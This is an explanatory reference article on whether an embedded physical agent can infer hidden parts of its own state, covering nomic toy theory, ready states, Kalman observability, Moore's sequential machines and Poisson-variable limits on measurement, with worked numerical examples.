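# Can an agent learn the parts of its own state that it cannot read directly?

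## What does it mean for an agent to lack direct access to part of its own state?

Philosophers and physicists call an agent embedded when it is part of the world it reasons about and subject to that world's laws. Such an agent has a physical state, and what it knows must depend on that state, though not necessarily on all of it. What a person knows, for example, presumably depends on some features of the brain and not on the exact motion of every atom in it. The question is whether an embedded agent can infer the rest of its state, or whether the laws of its world can prevent this.

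A pointer that slides along a scale has a position, q, and a momentum, p, at each moment. Together these two numbers make up its state, which is its complete physical condition at that moment, including whatever no observer can read. (The physics papers call this the "ontic state".) In this example, the agent's knowledge depends on the position alone, so the position is the agent's record. A pointer at rest on the mark 1 and a pointer moving quickly past the mark 1 have different states but the same record. The agent's hidden part consists of differences like this one, which exist in the agent but don't change its record.

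In *Epistemic horizons from deterministic laws* (2025, first circulated in 2024), Fankhauser, Gonda and De les Coves use a pointer as their example of an observer. They work in nomic toy theory, a deterministic classical theory of particles with linear dynamics ("nomic" means law-like). They define an observer as a system in the theory together with a choice of record, which they call the manifest variable. They acknowledge that this requires very little of an agent. A passive instrument without awareness or intentions qualifies, and "knowledge" means only the information stored in the record. "Position" is also a loose label for whichever half of the state carries the record. The state of an agent made of n particles consists of 2n numbers, and their definition puts n of them in the record.

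### What a record leaves open

A finite version is easy to check by hand. Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves (2026), in *The View from Within*, the sequel to that paper, draw the states of a single particle as a grid in which position and momentum can each take three values. Call them 0, 1 and 2. There are then nine states, written here as (position, momentum):

| | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 |
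|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum 2 | (0, 2) | (1, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Momentum 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Momentum 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |

The table shows the system from outside, where the pointer is always in exactly one cell. An agent whose record is its position can read only the column. Its record divides the nine states into three classes of three, and the agent cannot tell the members of a class apart by reading alone. If the record is 1, the state may be (1, 0), (1, 1) or (1, 2).

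Other records divide the grid differently. If the record never changes, all nine states fall into one class and the agent learns nothing from it. If the record is the whole state, each state is its own class. If the record is the sum q + p, counted modulo 3 so that 2 + 1 gives 0, the grid again splits into three classes of three, but they run diagonally instead of along rows or columns. The agent can then read a combination of its position and momentum, but neither one alone. So it is safer to think of the hidden part as a set of differences between states than as a list of unread quantities. In this case, the hidden difference is a step up in position together with a step down in momentum.

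Computer scientists reached much the same view in the 1980s. Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories of Knowledge in AI and Robotics*, contrasted two accounts of machine knowledge. On the usual account, a machine knows a fact if it stores a sentence that expresses the fact, or other sentences that entail it. On the alternative, knowledge is a relation between the state of the machine and the state of its environment. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, defined this relation precisely. They said that a component of a system knows a fact if the fact holds in every global state of the system in which that component has the same local state. In the pointer example, the agent therefore knows whatever is true of every possible state that shares its present record. Gonda and colleagues likewise count an agent as knowing a property if its record entails that property.

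A component's knowledge depends heavily on which states count as possible. Fagin and colleagues consider restrictions on the initial states, which determine what a component knows at the start, and restrictions on the transitions between states, which determine how it can learn more. Both can shrink a class of states without changing the record.

### Knowing more than one can read

An agent has direct access to a quantity if the agent's record differs whenever the quantity differs. The pointer has direct access to its position but not to its momentum. Indirect knowledge requires less, only that the record, the laws and whatever the agent may assume about the starting state together entail the quantity's value.

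Suppose the pointer drifts. At each step its momentum stays the same and its position advances by the momentum, so (q, p) becomes (q + p, p), again modulo 3. If the agent knows that the pointer started at position 0, the possible starting states are (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 2). One step later these have become (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). Each now has a different record, so an agent with a record of 1 can conclude that the pointer's momentum is 1, although the record is still only a position.

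Without the assumption about the start, the agent learns nothing about its momentum from a reading of 1 after one step. The reading could have come from (1, 0), (0, 1) or (2, 2), one state for each possible momentum.

A constraint of this kind on the starting state is a ready state. Together with the laws and the details of the interaction, it makes up the agent's background knowledge, which Gonda and colleagues call non-empirical. They do not require the record to contain this knowledge, though they point out that without it a record would have no connection to any property of another system. This assumption favors the agent, because a real embedded agent would have to store its knowledge of physics somewhere in its own state, and the model does not account for that space. The assumption seems reasonable for finding limits, since an agent that cannot infer its momentum when given the laws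 could not infer it without them.

The drift is an example of reversible dynamics, in which different earlier states always lead to different later states and every state has an earlier state that leads to it. On the grid, a reversible law can only rearrange the nine cells. If all nine were possible beforehand, all nine are possible afterwards, and each reading is still compatible with three momenta. So no reversible law lets an agent infer its present momentum if it could have started in any of the nine cells.

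Fankhauser and colleagues originally treated ready states as freely available. They argued that the agent can read its own position, so it can go ahead with a measurement only when the position has the required value. The sequel withdraws this argument. The position may not have the required value, and the chance that it does shrinks towards zero as the space of possible records gains dimensions. A more serious problem is that making an interaction depend on the position of one of the systems involved is itself a physical process, and the laws of the theory may exclude it. No other process in the theory can turn an unconstrained initial state into a constrained one either.

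The agent has to assume how the ready system started, and that assumption needs support from outside the theory. As possible support, Gonda and colleagues mention a low-entropy beginning of the universe and a reliable source of low-energy states, such as sunlight. Anything the agent learns by relying on the assumption is conditional on the ready system having started that way.

Measurements of other things need a ready state as well. In the position measurement that Fankhauser and colleagues work through, the pointer's position increases by the position of the object, x, so the final reading is x + q. If the agent knows that q was 0, it can read off x. If q could have been anything, the reading carries no information about x. (The pointer's hidden momentum also plays a part in this interaction, and their theorem on what an observer can learn about other things depends on it.)

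### The value then, the value now, and its use

An agent can learn what its momentum was without learning what it is now. Drift doesn't show this difference because it leaves the momentum unchanged, but a weight on a spring does. In suitable units, after a quarter of its period, the weight's position equals its old momentum and its momentum equals the negative of its old position, so (q, p) becomes (p, −q). An agent whose record is the position can now read its old momentum, and it needs no ready state to do this. But it knows nothing about its current momentum, because that depends on the old position, which is no longer on record.

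Retrodiction means learning the state a thing was in before an interaction, and prediction means learning the state the interaction left it in. This sense of "prediction" is narrower than usual and need not involve the distant future.

Now suppose the spring started in a ready state with position 0. The agent then also knows that its present momentum is 0, but it would have known this without looking at the scale. Jaeger (2004), restating the philosopher Fred Dretske's account of information, says that a signal carries the information that something is so if the signal and the subject's background knowledge together make it certain, but the background knowledge alone does not. By that standard, the reading carries information about the agent's old momentum but not about its present momentum.

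In quantum physics, knowledge of the past can be more precise than knowledge of the present. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Uncertainty Principle* (2001) recounts an example from Werner Heisenberg's 1930 Chicago lectures. If one knows an electron's velocity and then measures its position exactly, one can calculate where it was before the measurement. The position and momentum for those earlier times are then known more precisely than the uncertainty relation allows. Heisenberg accepted this but saw little value in it, because these values can't be used as initial conditions for a prediction or checked by experiment. In *Knowledge of Past and Future in Quantum Mechanics* (1931), however, Einstein, Podolsky and Tolman argued that quantum mechanics makes the description of past events uncertain too.

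The toy theory contains a classical counterpart to Heisenberg's case. Fankhauser and colleagues describe an observer that measures a particle's momentum with one pointer and then its position with another. The observer then knows the complete state the particle had between the two measurements, but not its complete state before or after them.

Heisenberg's complaint was about how knowledge can be used, and even knowledge of the present can be of limited use. Fagin and colleagues stress that their notion of knowledge is external. A designer ascribes knowledge to a component when reasoning about the system, but the component cannot use it to answer questions. An agent's record and the physical laws might together entail its momentum, even if the agent cannot carry out the deduction. An agent that can carry it out may still lack control. Gonda and colleagues describe an observer that can infer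 the exact state of an object after a measurement but cannot put the object into a state chosen in advance. Their model also leaves out the choice of which interaction to perform, so it provides little guidance on how an agent should act on what it knows.

### Hidden does not yet mean unknowable

Fankhauser and colleagues argue that an agent with no direct access to some of its own degrees of freedom could still learn about them indirectly, and that whether it can do so depends on the dynamical laws of its world. In their view, the pointer's inability to read its momentum does not fully justify the conclusion that its self-knowledge is limited. They assume the restriction on reading, but any resulting limit on self-knowledge would have to be derived from the laws.

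The drifting pointer supports them slightly, at least where a ready state is available. They are less encouraging about whether measuring its own momentum helps an agent learn more about other things.

*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, a preprint from January 2026, starts from a system that preserves only a coarse encoding of its internal state. Different internal states can share one encoding, and the system cannot tell those states apart. The preprint concludes that there are "absolute physical limits on self-knowledge".

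The premise establishes a lack of direct access at a given moment, but it does not exclude a ready state that rules out one of the candidates, or a later record that separates them. The preprint's own argument about prediction points to such a record. It holds that the system cannot perfectly predict its coarse future because it does not know which internal state it is in, which matters only if the candidates lead to different coarse futures. If they do, the later encoding will differ between them, and a system that has kept its earlier encoding can find out afterwards which state it had been in, even though it could not have perfectly predicted its future from the earlier encoding alone.

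This ignorance does not come from the more familiar sources, several of which Fankhauser and colleagues set aside at the start of their paper. In a chaotic system, small errors about the starting conditions grow until forecasts fail. Other systems take far too much computation to predict in practice. In an indeterministic world, the past and the laws together do not determine what happens next. The pointer on the grid has an exact record, follows a simple deterministic law, and requires only trivial arithmetic. If its agent cannot learn the momentum, a faster computer or a finer scale would not help.

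## When do the laws let an agent work out its hidden state from what it can read?

The drifting pointer could learn its momentum because, under its law, momentum affects position, which the agent can read. Under some other laws, the hidden part of the state never affects anything the agent can read. To tell which laws help, it is easiest to start with an outside observer who reads one part of the agent's state at regular intervals and writes the readings in a notebook. Control engineers worked out in the early 1960s exactly what such an observer can learn when the laws are linear. An embedded agent needs a different test, mainly because it has no notebook outside itself.

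### What an outside observer can learn

Suppose the state at time t is a list of n numbers, x(t). For a single particle n is 2, since the list holds a position and a momentum. At each step the law multiplies the list by a fixed matrix A. The observer doesn't see the whole list but only Cx(t), where the matrix C picks out whatever is readable:

x(t+1) = Ax(t),  y(t) = Cx(t)

The successive readings are Cx(0), CAx(0), CA²x(0) and so on. Each one gives the observer linear equations for the unknown starting state x(0). The observer can solve them exactly when the stacked matrix

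C
CA
…
CA^(n−1)

has rank n, meaning that n of its rows are independent. Reading for longer doesn't help. As the textbook chapter *Controllability and Observability* explains for the continuous-time version, the Cayley–Hamilton theorem makes any further equations combinations of those already in the stack. Once the observer has x(0), the law gives every later state as well.

Engineers call a system that passes this test observable. The engineering society IEEE credits Rudolf Kalman with introducing the concept in 1960. In *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, Kalman (1963) used the rank to count the independent quantities an observer can recover, so the test is informative even when the system fails it. If the rank is less than n, some nonzero lists x make Cx, CAx and all the later terms zero. Together with zero, these lists form the unobservable subspace. Adding any of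 them to the state leaves every present and future reading unchanged.

Kalman defines a system as completely observable if no choice of coordinates splits its state variables into two groups where the second affects neither the first nor the readings. An agent can therefore learn a quantity it never reads directly, if that quantity influences something the agent does read.

Small cases illustrate the test. The free particle is the same system as the drifting pointer, with A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]]. The weight on a spring advances by a quarter of its period at each step, with A = [[0, 1], [−1, 0]].

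| Law | Quantity read | C | CA | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free particle | Position | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 |
| Free particle | Momentum | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Weight on a spring | Momentum | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 2 |

An observer who reads the free particle's position twice can find its momentum by subtracting the first reading from the second. This also works on the three-valued grid. If the position is 1 and then 0, the momentum must be 2, because 1 + 2 = 0 modulo 3.

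An observer who reads the free particle's momentum gets the same number every time and never learns the position. Gilbert (1963) described unobservable systems as having modes of behavior that nobody can determine from the available outputs. The particle's position is unobservable because the law is the same everywhere. Sliding the particle's whole path along the line gives another path that obeys the law and produces the same momentum readings. More generally, if a change to the state doesn't affect the reading, and making the change before a step of the law gives the same result as making it after, then no series of readings can reveal the change.

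The spring removes this symmetry because its pull depends on how far the weight is from the center. A quarter of a period after the first reading, the weight's momentum equals the negative of its old position, so two momentum readings determine the whole state. In both cases the observer reads momentum and position is hidden, but the observer can work out the position only under the spring's law, not the free particle's. This supports the claim by Fankhauser and colleagues that we can't tell whether an agent can learn a quantity it lacks direct access to until we know the dynamics.

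With the spring, whether the observer can work out the momentum also depends on the time between readings. Suppose it reads the position every half period instead of every quarter. After half a period the weight has the opposite position and the opposite momentum, so the readings run q, −q, q, −q, the rank falls to 1, and the momentum is unobservable. The spring behaves as before, but the matrix A is different because it describes how the state changes from one reading to the next.

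The test also assumes perfect readings. If each step shifts the position by only a thousandth of the momentum, the particle still passes with rank 2, but any error in the difference between two successive positions becomes a thousand times larger in the estimate of the momentum. So full rank shows that perfect readings would be enough to work out the hidden state, but an observer with an imprecise instrument may not be able to.

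The hidden part of a state can be a combination of familiar physical quantities rather than any one of them. Kalman describes an electrical network with an inductor and a capacitor, in which the experimenter applies a voltage and reads the current flowing in. When the components match in a certain way, the current depends on the difference between the inductor's magnetic flux and the capacitor's charge (in suitable units), but not on their sum. The voltage changes the sum but not the difference. If the network starts at rest, the difference stays at zero and the current follows the voltage exactly as it would in a plain resistor, so the experimenter cannot tell from the current that the flux and charge are changing.

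So far the observer has known the law. Kalman's main theorem concerns an experimenter who doesn't, and who can only apply sharp kicks to a system at rest and watch the outputs. From these data the experimenter can identify only the part of the system that the inputs can influence and the outputs reflect, and that part only up to a choice of coordinates. An experimenter who kicked the network would conclude that it was a resistor. If an agent had to discover its own laws this way, it would seem unable to find out even that it had an unobservable part, let alone what state that part was in. Assuming that the agent already knows its laws is therefore a large concession.

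### When one experiment spoils another

The outside observer can run into another obstacle when the laws are not linear. In 1956 Edward Moore studied sequential machines, which have finitely many states. At each step such a machine displays an output, receives an input and moves to a next state that depends on the input. Moore showed that an experimenter may be able to tell any two states of a machine apart and yet be unable to find out, with any single experiment, which state the machine started in. Four states are enough for this:

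| State | Output | Next state after input 0 | Next state after input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | d | c |
| b | 0 | a | c |
| c | 0 | d | d |
| d | 1 | b | b |

An output of 1 at the start identifies d immediately. An output of 0 leaves a, b and c. If the experimenter then enters 0, the machine moves to d from either a or c, and no later output can show which of the two it was in. If the experimenter enters 1 instead, the machine moves to c from either a or b, and those two can no longer be told apart. Any two of the three states can be distinguished with the right input, since entering 0 separates a from b and b from c, and entering 1 separates a from c. An experimenter with two copies of the machine in the same state could enter 0 in one and 1 in the other, but with only one copy, the first input determines which pair can never be told apart.

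Kalman remarks that his theory and Moore's deal with the same abstract facts in different mathematical settings. He is comparing his own result about linear systems with the theorem that every machine of a suitable kind has a smallest equivalent in which all states are distinguishable. Unlike in Moore's machines, no choice of input can spoil the experiment in a linear system, because a known input adds a known amount to each later reading, and the observer can subtract it.

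Like linearity, reversibility avoids the trap of two possible states merging into one before the experimenter has separated them. If each input merely rearranges the states, candidates that differ now will still differ later. The experimenter can separate one pair, then any two candidates that remain, and continue until only one is left. So if every pair of states in a reversible machine is distinguishable, one sufficiently long experiment identifies the starting state. Limits on knowledge that appear under fully reversible laws must have a cause other than merging.

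Moore also proved that no finite experiment can identify a completely unknown machine. However long the experiment runs, some larger machine would give the same outputs up to that point and different outputs later. This is a more severe version of the problem facing an experimenter who doesn't know the law.

### Nonlinear laws with continuous states

In 1963 Kalman wrote that nothing was known about nonlinear problems in this area. Control theorists have since extended the rank test to them by replacing CA, CA² and the later terms with successive time derivatives of the output. If enough of these derivatives vary independently near a given state, an observer can tell that state from its neighbors, but may still confuse it with a state far away. For example, an observer who reads only how far the weight on a spring is from the center, and not on which side, can never distinguish the state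 (q, p) from (−q, −p), although the two are usually far apart.

Takens' theorem (1981) covers smooth systems whose states form a bounded space of d dimensions. In such a system, 2d + 1 successive readings of a single quantity are generically enough to distinguish all the states, so an observer can reconstruct the states without knowing the law. The reconstruction preserves the system's behavior but may stretch and bend the space of states. The observer therefore learns which state the system is in, but not which feature of the reconstruction is, for example, the momentum.

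"Generically" means that exceptions exist but that almost any small change to the law or to the measured quantity removes them. Within the linear theory, the free particle read by its momentum is one such exception. If the reading also depends slightly on the position, so that C = (ε, 1) for some tiny nonzero ε, then CA = (ε, 1 + ε). The determinant of the stack is ε², which isn't zero, so the position becomes observable. A quantity that is permanently hidden from an outside observer therefore usually depends on an exact symmetry or an exact absence of influence. If ε is very small, though, working out the position would again require impractically precise readings.

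### The notebook is part of the agent

The outside observer has the advantage of a notebook that starts blank, holds as many readings as necessary, and isn't counted as part of the system. An embedded agent has to keep its old readings in its own state. Those it can still read are part of its present record, and it can't use the rest now. The agent's knowledge at a given moment therefore depends only on its present record.

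The following test for this situation is original to this reference, but it applies to the agent's own state a construction that Gonda and colleagues use for learning about another system. Suppose for now that the agent has no contact with its surroundings. Let the matrix M describe everything that happens to the agent's state between the start and the present, including any copying of readings into memory. M is invertible because the dynamics are reversible. Let the matrix E pick out the record from the present state, and let V be the subspace of starting states that the ready state allows (for example, all the states with position 0).

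If the agent starts in a state s belonging to V, its present state is Ms and its record is EMs. Another permitted start s′ leads to the same record exactly when EM(s − s′) = 0. The difference s − s′ also belongs to V, because V is a subspace. The agent can therefore confuse two permitted starts exactly when V contains a nonzero difference that EM turns into zero. The differences that EM turns into zero form its kernel, ker(EM), so the record determines the starting state exactly when

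V ∩ ker(EM) = {0}

The condition is that the ready state and the kernel have only zero in common. Because M is invertible and the agent knows M, it can work out its present state if it can work out its starting state, and vice versa. The same condition is therefore necessary and sufficient for the agent to know its complete present state.

When it holds, EM sends different members of V to different records, so V can't have more dimensions than there are independent quantities in the record:

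dim V ≤ rank E

This counting bound doesn't depend on the laws. Satisfying it is necessary but not sufficient. If the agent fails the criterion, the number of independent quantities it still doesn't know about itself is dim(V ∩ ker(EM)), which is at least dim V − rank E.

Gonda and colleagues observe that a record covering half of a subject's degrees of freedom can't uniquely specify the subject's own state. This is correct for the record alone, but if a ready state leaves no more than half of the quantities open, the record and the background knowledge together may specify the subject's state.

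The criterion covers every way of using memory, since M includes the copying. Take an agent that consists of a drifting pointer and a readable memory cell containing a number m. The agent adds its position to the cell, which then contains m + q, and lets the pointer drift for one step. Its record is now the pair (q + p, m + q). If the cell started at 0, the agent reads its old position from the cell and its new position from the pointer, and the difference is its momentum. If the cell could have started at any value, the agent has two readings for three unknowns, and every momentum is compatible with every record. (The example treats copying as harmless to the pointer. Physical copying can disturb what it copies.)

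Kalman's test is the special case in which the agent starts with enough blank memory to record what an outside observer would, and can fill it without side effects. Suppose the agent has one blank, readable memory cell for each number the observer would write down, and fills the cells in order. From any permitted start, the cells then contain Cx, CAx, CA²x and so on, which is the stack from the rank test. The agent can therefore work out its whole state if and only if the stack has rank n.

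### With no ready state

If the agent could have started in any state, V is the whole space, and the criterion requires ker(EM) to contain only zero. Since M is invertible, this happens only when ker(E) also contains only zero, which means that the agent has no hidden part.

The agent can't have even partial knowledge of its hidden part because, as on the three-valued grid, a reversible law leaves every present state possible. Its present record carries no information about its present hidden part, no matter how long the agent has existed or how it has stored its readings. Similarly, Gonda and colleagues prove that in any theory with reversible dynamics, an observer without a ready state can't learn anything about the present state of another system it has measured.

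The agent's starting state is a different case, because the record is EMs and each independent quantity in it gives the agent one independent fact about that state. The law determines which facts the agent gets. A quarter period on the spring gives it its old momentum, as before, but one step of drift gives it only the sum of its old position and old momentum, which isn't enough to determine either.

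Without a ready state, an agent can't collect facts about its past until they add up to a complete starting state. For example, an agent on a spring can read its position at the start and again a quarter period later, when its starting momentum has become its position. If it still remembered the first reading, it would know its whole starting state and could use the law to calculate its present state. That is impossible without a ready state, so the agent can't have kept a reliable memory of the first reading. To keep one, it would have needed a memory cell with a known starting value, which it didn't have.

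Knowledge of other things is less restricted in this respect. Gonda and colleagues show that an observer that can read its own entire state can swap states with another particle and then know exactly what state the particle was in before. It learns nothing about the particle's present state, because the particle now has the unknown state that was swapped into it. By contrast, an agent cut off from its surroundings could calculate its present state if it knew its entire past state.

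Contact with the surroundings changes this only if something outside the agent is in a ready state. In that case, the agent could swap states with a particle known to be at rest at position 0. It would then know its whole state, since it would be at rest at position 0. But it would not have learned its earlier momentum, which the other particle would now have.

Some cases fall between having a ready state and having none, and a strict subspace V leaves them out. Suppose the pointer on the three-valued grid started at position 0 with probability 1/2 and at positions 1 and 2 with probability 1/4 each, and its momentum was equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2 whatever its position. If the agent reads 1 after one step of drift, the momentum is 1 with probability 1/2, and 0 or 2 with probability 1/4 each. The agent has learned something about the momentum but can't be certain of it. If all nine starting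 states had been equally likely, all nine states would still be equally likely after any reversible law, and each momentum would keep a probability of 1/3 whatever the agent read.

### With a ready state

A ready state makes complete self-knowledge possible, at least at some moments. Let the agent be a weight on a spring that starts at position 0 with an unknown momentum p, and let its record be its position. V has one dimension and the record has one independent quantity, so the counting bound allows the agent to know everything. Whether it actually does depends on when it looks:

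| Time since the start | Position (the record) | Momentum | Does the agent know its state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | p | No |
| An eighth of a period | p/√2 | p/√2 | Yes |
| A quarter of a period | p | 0 | Yes |
| Half a period | 0 | −p | No |

A quarter period after the start, the agent knows its whole state, but it would have known that its momentum was 0 even without the reading. The reading at an eighth of a period is more useful for learning its present state. The momentum could then have any value, and the agent learns it from the scale because it equals the position. At half a period, the weight is back at 0 whatever its momentum was, so V lies inside ker(EM) and the agent knows as little as it did at the start. This cycle repeats every half period unless the agent has saved an earlier reading in blank memory.

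A free particle whose record is its momentum is a more surprising case, because an outside observer can never find its position from the readings. If the agent knows that it started at position 0, it can multiply its momentum by the time elapsed and add the result to its starting position. Sailors found their position in much the same way, by dead reckoning from a known port. Observability in Kalman's sense is thus not necessary for an agent to know its own state. Nor is it sufficient, since the free particle read by its position is observable, and without a ready state the agent still can't tell its present momentum. (An outside observer who also knew where the particle had started could of course use dead reckoning too.)

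An agent that is slightly wrong about its starting state can misjudge its hidden state without noticing. Suppose the agent assumes that the weight on the spring started at 0, but it started at a small distance δ from 0. An eighth of a period later, the agent reads the weight's position and concludes that the momentum has the same value, when it is actually lower by √2 δ. The agent can't discover the error from its record, because a weight that started exactly at 0 with a slightly different momentum would have produced the same reading.

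## How does hidden momentum limit what an observer can learn about other things?

When an agent measures something other than itself, the measurement changes the object by an amount that depends on the agent's hidden momentum. This limits what the agent can learn about the object. Fankhauser and colleagues prove that, in nomic toy theory, if the agent's record is its position and it starts with no knowledge of the object, it can learn at most half of the independent quantities that make up the object's state, and only certain halves. The proof is short once it is clear which interactions the theory allows.

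### Which interactions the laws allow

Physicists call the space of all a system's possible states its phase space. A linear quantity is a sum of the system's positions and momenta with fixed coefficients, such as q + p for one particle or q₁ − q₂ for two. Take two linear quantities of a single particle, f = aq + bp and g = cq + dp. Their Poisson bracket is the number

{f, g} = ad − bc

For several particles, the bracket is the sum of this number over all the particles. The bracket of q with p is therefore 1, the bracket of p with q is −1, and the bracket of any quantity with itself is 0. Quantities that belong to different particles also have bracket 0.

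A linear law is symplectic if the new positions and momenta have the same brackets with one another as the old ones did. The reversible laws of nomic toy theory are the symplectic ones, together with shifts of the state by a constant. Classical mechanics produces laws of this kind when a system's energy is at most quadratic in the positions and momenta. The law for a free particle is symplectic, since {q + p, p} = 1, and so is the law for a weight on a spring, since {p, −q} = 1. A law that reversed the momentum and left the position unchanged would not be symplectic, because {q, −p} = −1.

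With more than one particle, preserving brackets is a stronger condition than preserving phase-space volume. Halving q₁ and p₁ while doubling q₂ and p₂ leaves the volume unchanged, but it reduces {q₁, p₁} from 1 to 1/4. Fankhauser and colleagues point out that preserving volume alone would not stop a particle's position and momentum from both becoming sharply defined.

In the position measurement, the pointer moves by the object's position. If the object has position q and momentum p, and the pointer has position Q and momentum P, then the pointer ends at Q + q. The laws require something else to change too. The pointer's position and the object's momentum belong to different systems, so their bracket must be 0 both before and after the interaction. If the object's momentum stayed the same, the bracket afterward would be {Q + q, p} = {q, p} = 1.

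The object's momentum can restore the balance by changing to p − P, because {Q + q, p − P} = {q, p} − {Q, P} = 0. The full interaction is then:

- object: q stays the same, and p becomes p − P
- pointer: Q becomes Q + q, and P stays the same

(In Hamiltonian mechanics, an interaction energy of qP acting for one unit of time has this effect.) So as the pointer registers the object's position, it pushes back on the object by an amount equal to the pointer's own momentum.

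For example, let the object start at (3, 7), meaning position 3 and momentum 7, and let the pointer start at (0, 2). Afterwards the object is at (3, 5) and the pointer at (3, 2). The agent knows that the pointer started at 0, so it can conclude from its record of 3 that the object's position is 3. It can't tell that the object's momentum has dropped by 2, because other values of its own momentum would have led to the same record:

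| Pointer's momentum | Object before | Object after | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | (3, 7) | (3, 8) | 3 |
| 0 | (3, 7) | (3, 7) | 3 |
| 2 | (3, 7) | (3, 5) | 3 |

### Which quantities an agent can measure

The agent may use several pointers at once, and its record is then all their positions. Fankhauser and colleagues define a measurement as a ready state for these positions together with a reversible interaction between the pointers and the object. We can assume the ready positions are all 0, since the agent can correct for any other known starting value.

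A measurement fixes a property of the object if the agent can calculate the property's value before the interaction from the record after it, whatever the pointers' hidden momenta were. Formally, Z is a fixed property if there is some function f such that

Z(object's state before) = f(record after)

for every state of the object and every starting momentum of the pointers. This is retrodiction.

If part of the record depends on the hidden momenta, that part is useless to the agent. Whatever state the object is in, some starting momentum would make that part 0. Since f has to work for every starting momentum, it must give the right answer even when that part is 0, so the agent loses nothing by ignoring it.

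An agent can measure a set of linear quantities together if and only if the Poisson bracket of every pair is 0 (Theorem 3.1, the paper's main result). Such a set is called a Poisson variable.

For a single particle, ad − bc is 0 only if one of the two quantities is a multiple of the other, so the agent can measure the position, the momentum or any other one linear quantity, but not two independent ones. For n particles, a Poisson variable contains at most n independent quantities out of 2n, which can include both positions and momenta. With two particles, the agent can learn the separation q₁ − q₂ together with the total momentum p₁ + p₂, because the particles contribute 1 and −1 to the bracket, which sum to 0. It can't learn q₁ + q₂ together with p₁ + p₂, because that bracket is 2.

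#### Poisson variables are measurable

The first half of the proof constructs a suitable interaction. Let Z be a matrix with one row for each quantity to be measured, and let the agent have one pointer for each row. Write s for the list of the object's positions and momenta, and Q and P for the lists of the pointers' positions and momenta. The matrix Ω has the blocks [[0, 1], [−1, 0]], so ZΩZᵀ is a table of the brackets between the measured quantities. The interaction is:

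s becomes s + ΩZᵀP
Q becomes Q + Zs
P stays the same

For the position measurement, Z is (1, 0), so ΩZᵀP leaves q unchanged and changes p by −P, as before.

This interaction is symplectic if it preserves the brackets. The new positions of pointers i and j have the bracket {Qᵢ + Zᵢ, Qⱼ + Zⱼ}, which equals {Zᵢ, Zⱼ} because the old positions have bracket 0 with each other and with everything in the object. This bracket must be 0, and it is if Z is a Poisson variable. The push on the object keeps the brackets between the object and the pointers' positions at 0, as it did in the position measurement. The remaining brackets are unaffected. The interaction is therefore allowed, and if the pointers start at 0, the record afterwards is exactly Zs, with no contribution from the hidden momenta.

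#### Nothing else is measurable

The second half starts from any interaction the theory allows. In the part of the final record that doesn't depend on the hidden momenta, each entry has the form Zᵢ + Rᵢ, where Zᵢ is a linear quantity of the object before the interaction and Rᵢ is a combination of the pointers' starting positions.

One can work out the bracket of two such entries in two ways. Both entries are positions of pointers after the interaction. Positions have bracket 0 with each other, and the interaction preserves brackets, so the result must be 0. But the bracket is also {Zᵢ, Zⱼ} + {Rᵢ, Rⱼ}, since the object and the pointers are different systems. The second term is 0, because Rᵢ and Rⱼ contain only positions. Therefore {Zᵢ, Zⱼ} = 0, which means that Z is a Poisson variable. (In the paper this is one block of a matrix identity, and it reads ZΩZᵀ = 0.)

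The argument depends on the agent's ignorance of its own momentum. If Rᵢ and Rⱼ could include the pointers' momenta, their bracket might be −1 and cancel a bracket of 1 between the measured quantities. The laws allow such records, in which one entry depends on the object's position and another on its momentum. But the readings then also depend on the hidden momentum, which the agent can't subtract without knowing its value.

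### Measuring momentum first and position second

The observer with two pointers, which learns the complete state an object had between two measurements, is a case of this mixing. To measure momentum, a pointer moves by p, and the object's position changes by the pointer's momentum. Suppose pointer A measures the object's momentum in this way and pointer B then measures its position:

| Time | Object | Pointer A | Pointer B |
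|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (3, 7) | (0, 2) | (0, 4) |
| After A measures momentum | (5, 7) | (7, 2) | (0, 4) |
| After B measures position | (5, 3) | (7, 2) | (5, 4) |

At the end, the agent has recorded a momentum of 7 and a position of 5. A's measurement didn't change the object's momentum, so the momentum was 7 at the start and between the measurements. B's measurement didn't change the position, so the position was 5 between the measurements and is still 5 at the end. The agent can therefore work out that the object was at (5, 7) between the measurements. It doesn't know the object's starting position, which was 5 minus A's hidden momentum, or its final momentum, which is 7 minus B's hidden momentum.

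This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the object's state before the whole process. Fankhauser and colleagues add that the agent can never hold a record of a previously unknown state while the object is still in that state. The agent helped produce the state it does come to know, since A's push moved the object from 3 to 5.

The example also shows why the theorem has to assume that the agent has no prior knowledge of the object. If the agent had known at the start that the momentum was 7, a single position measurement would have given it the object's complete state just before that measurement. Fankhauser and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that knowledge about the world has to come from some interaction, and that an earlier interaction should count as part of the learning process. If it does, the theorem applies to the whole process.

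Assuming that the agent starts with no knowledge of the object seems a fair way to measure what interactions can achieve, but it fits awkwardly with the ready state, which is also prior knowledge and couldn't have been produced by any process in the theory. If a pointer can start at a known position, it isn't obvious why an object couldn't start with a known momentum. It may be better to treat the assumption as part of the question and ask how much an agent can learn about an object it initially knows nothing about. Even with prior knowledge, the agent in the example wouldn't have known the object's present state, because B's push would still have made the momentum uncertain.

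Fankhauser and colleagues argue that the agent also cannot solve the problem by measuring A's momentum beforehand, because the extra measurement causes a disturbance of its own.

### The same limit as a postulate

The physicist Robert Spekkens had earlier assumed this limit as the starting point for a toy theory in *In defense of the epistemic view of quantum states* (2008). Under what he called the knowledge-balance principle, when an observer knows as much as possible about a system, the amount it knows about the state must equal the amount it doesn't know. The simplest system has four possible states. Two yes/no questions are enough to identify the state, but the observer can have the answer to only one of them.

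Spekkens wanted to show that quantum states could represent incomplete knowledge of an underlying reality. His theory has counterparts of many phenomena that physicists usually regard as distinctively quantum, such as teleportation and the impossibility of copying an unknown state. It doesn't reproduce the violation of Bell inequalities, so it can't fully explain quantum theory.

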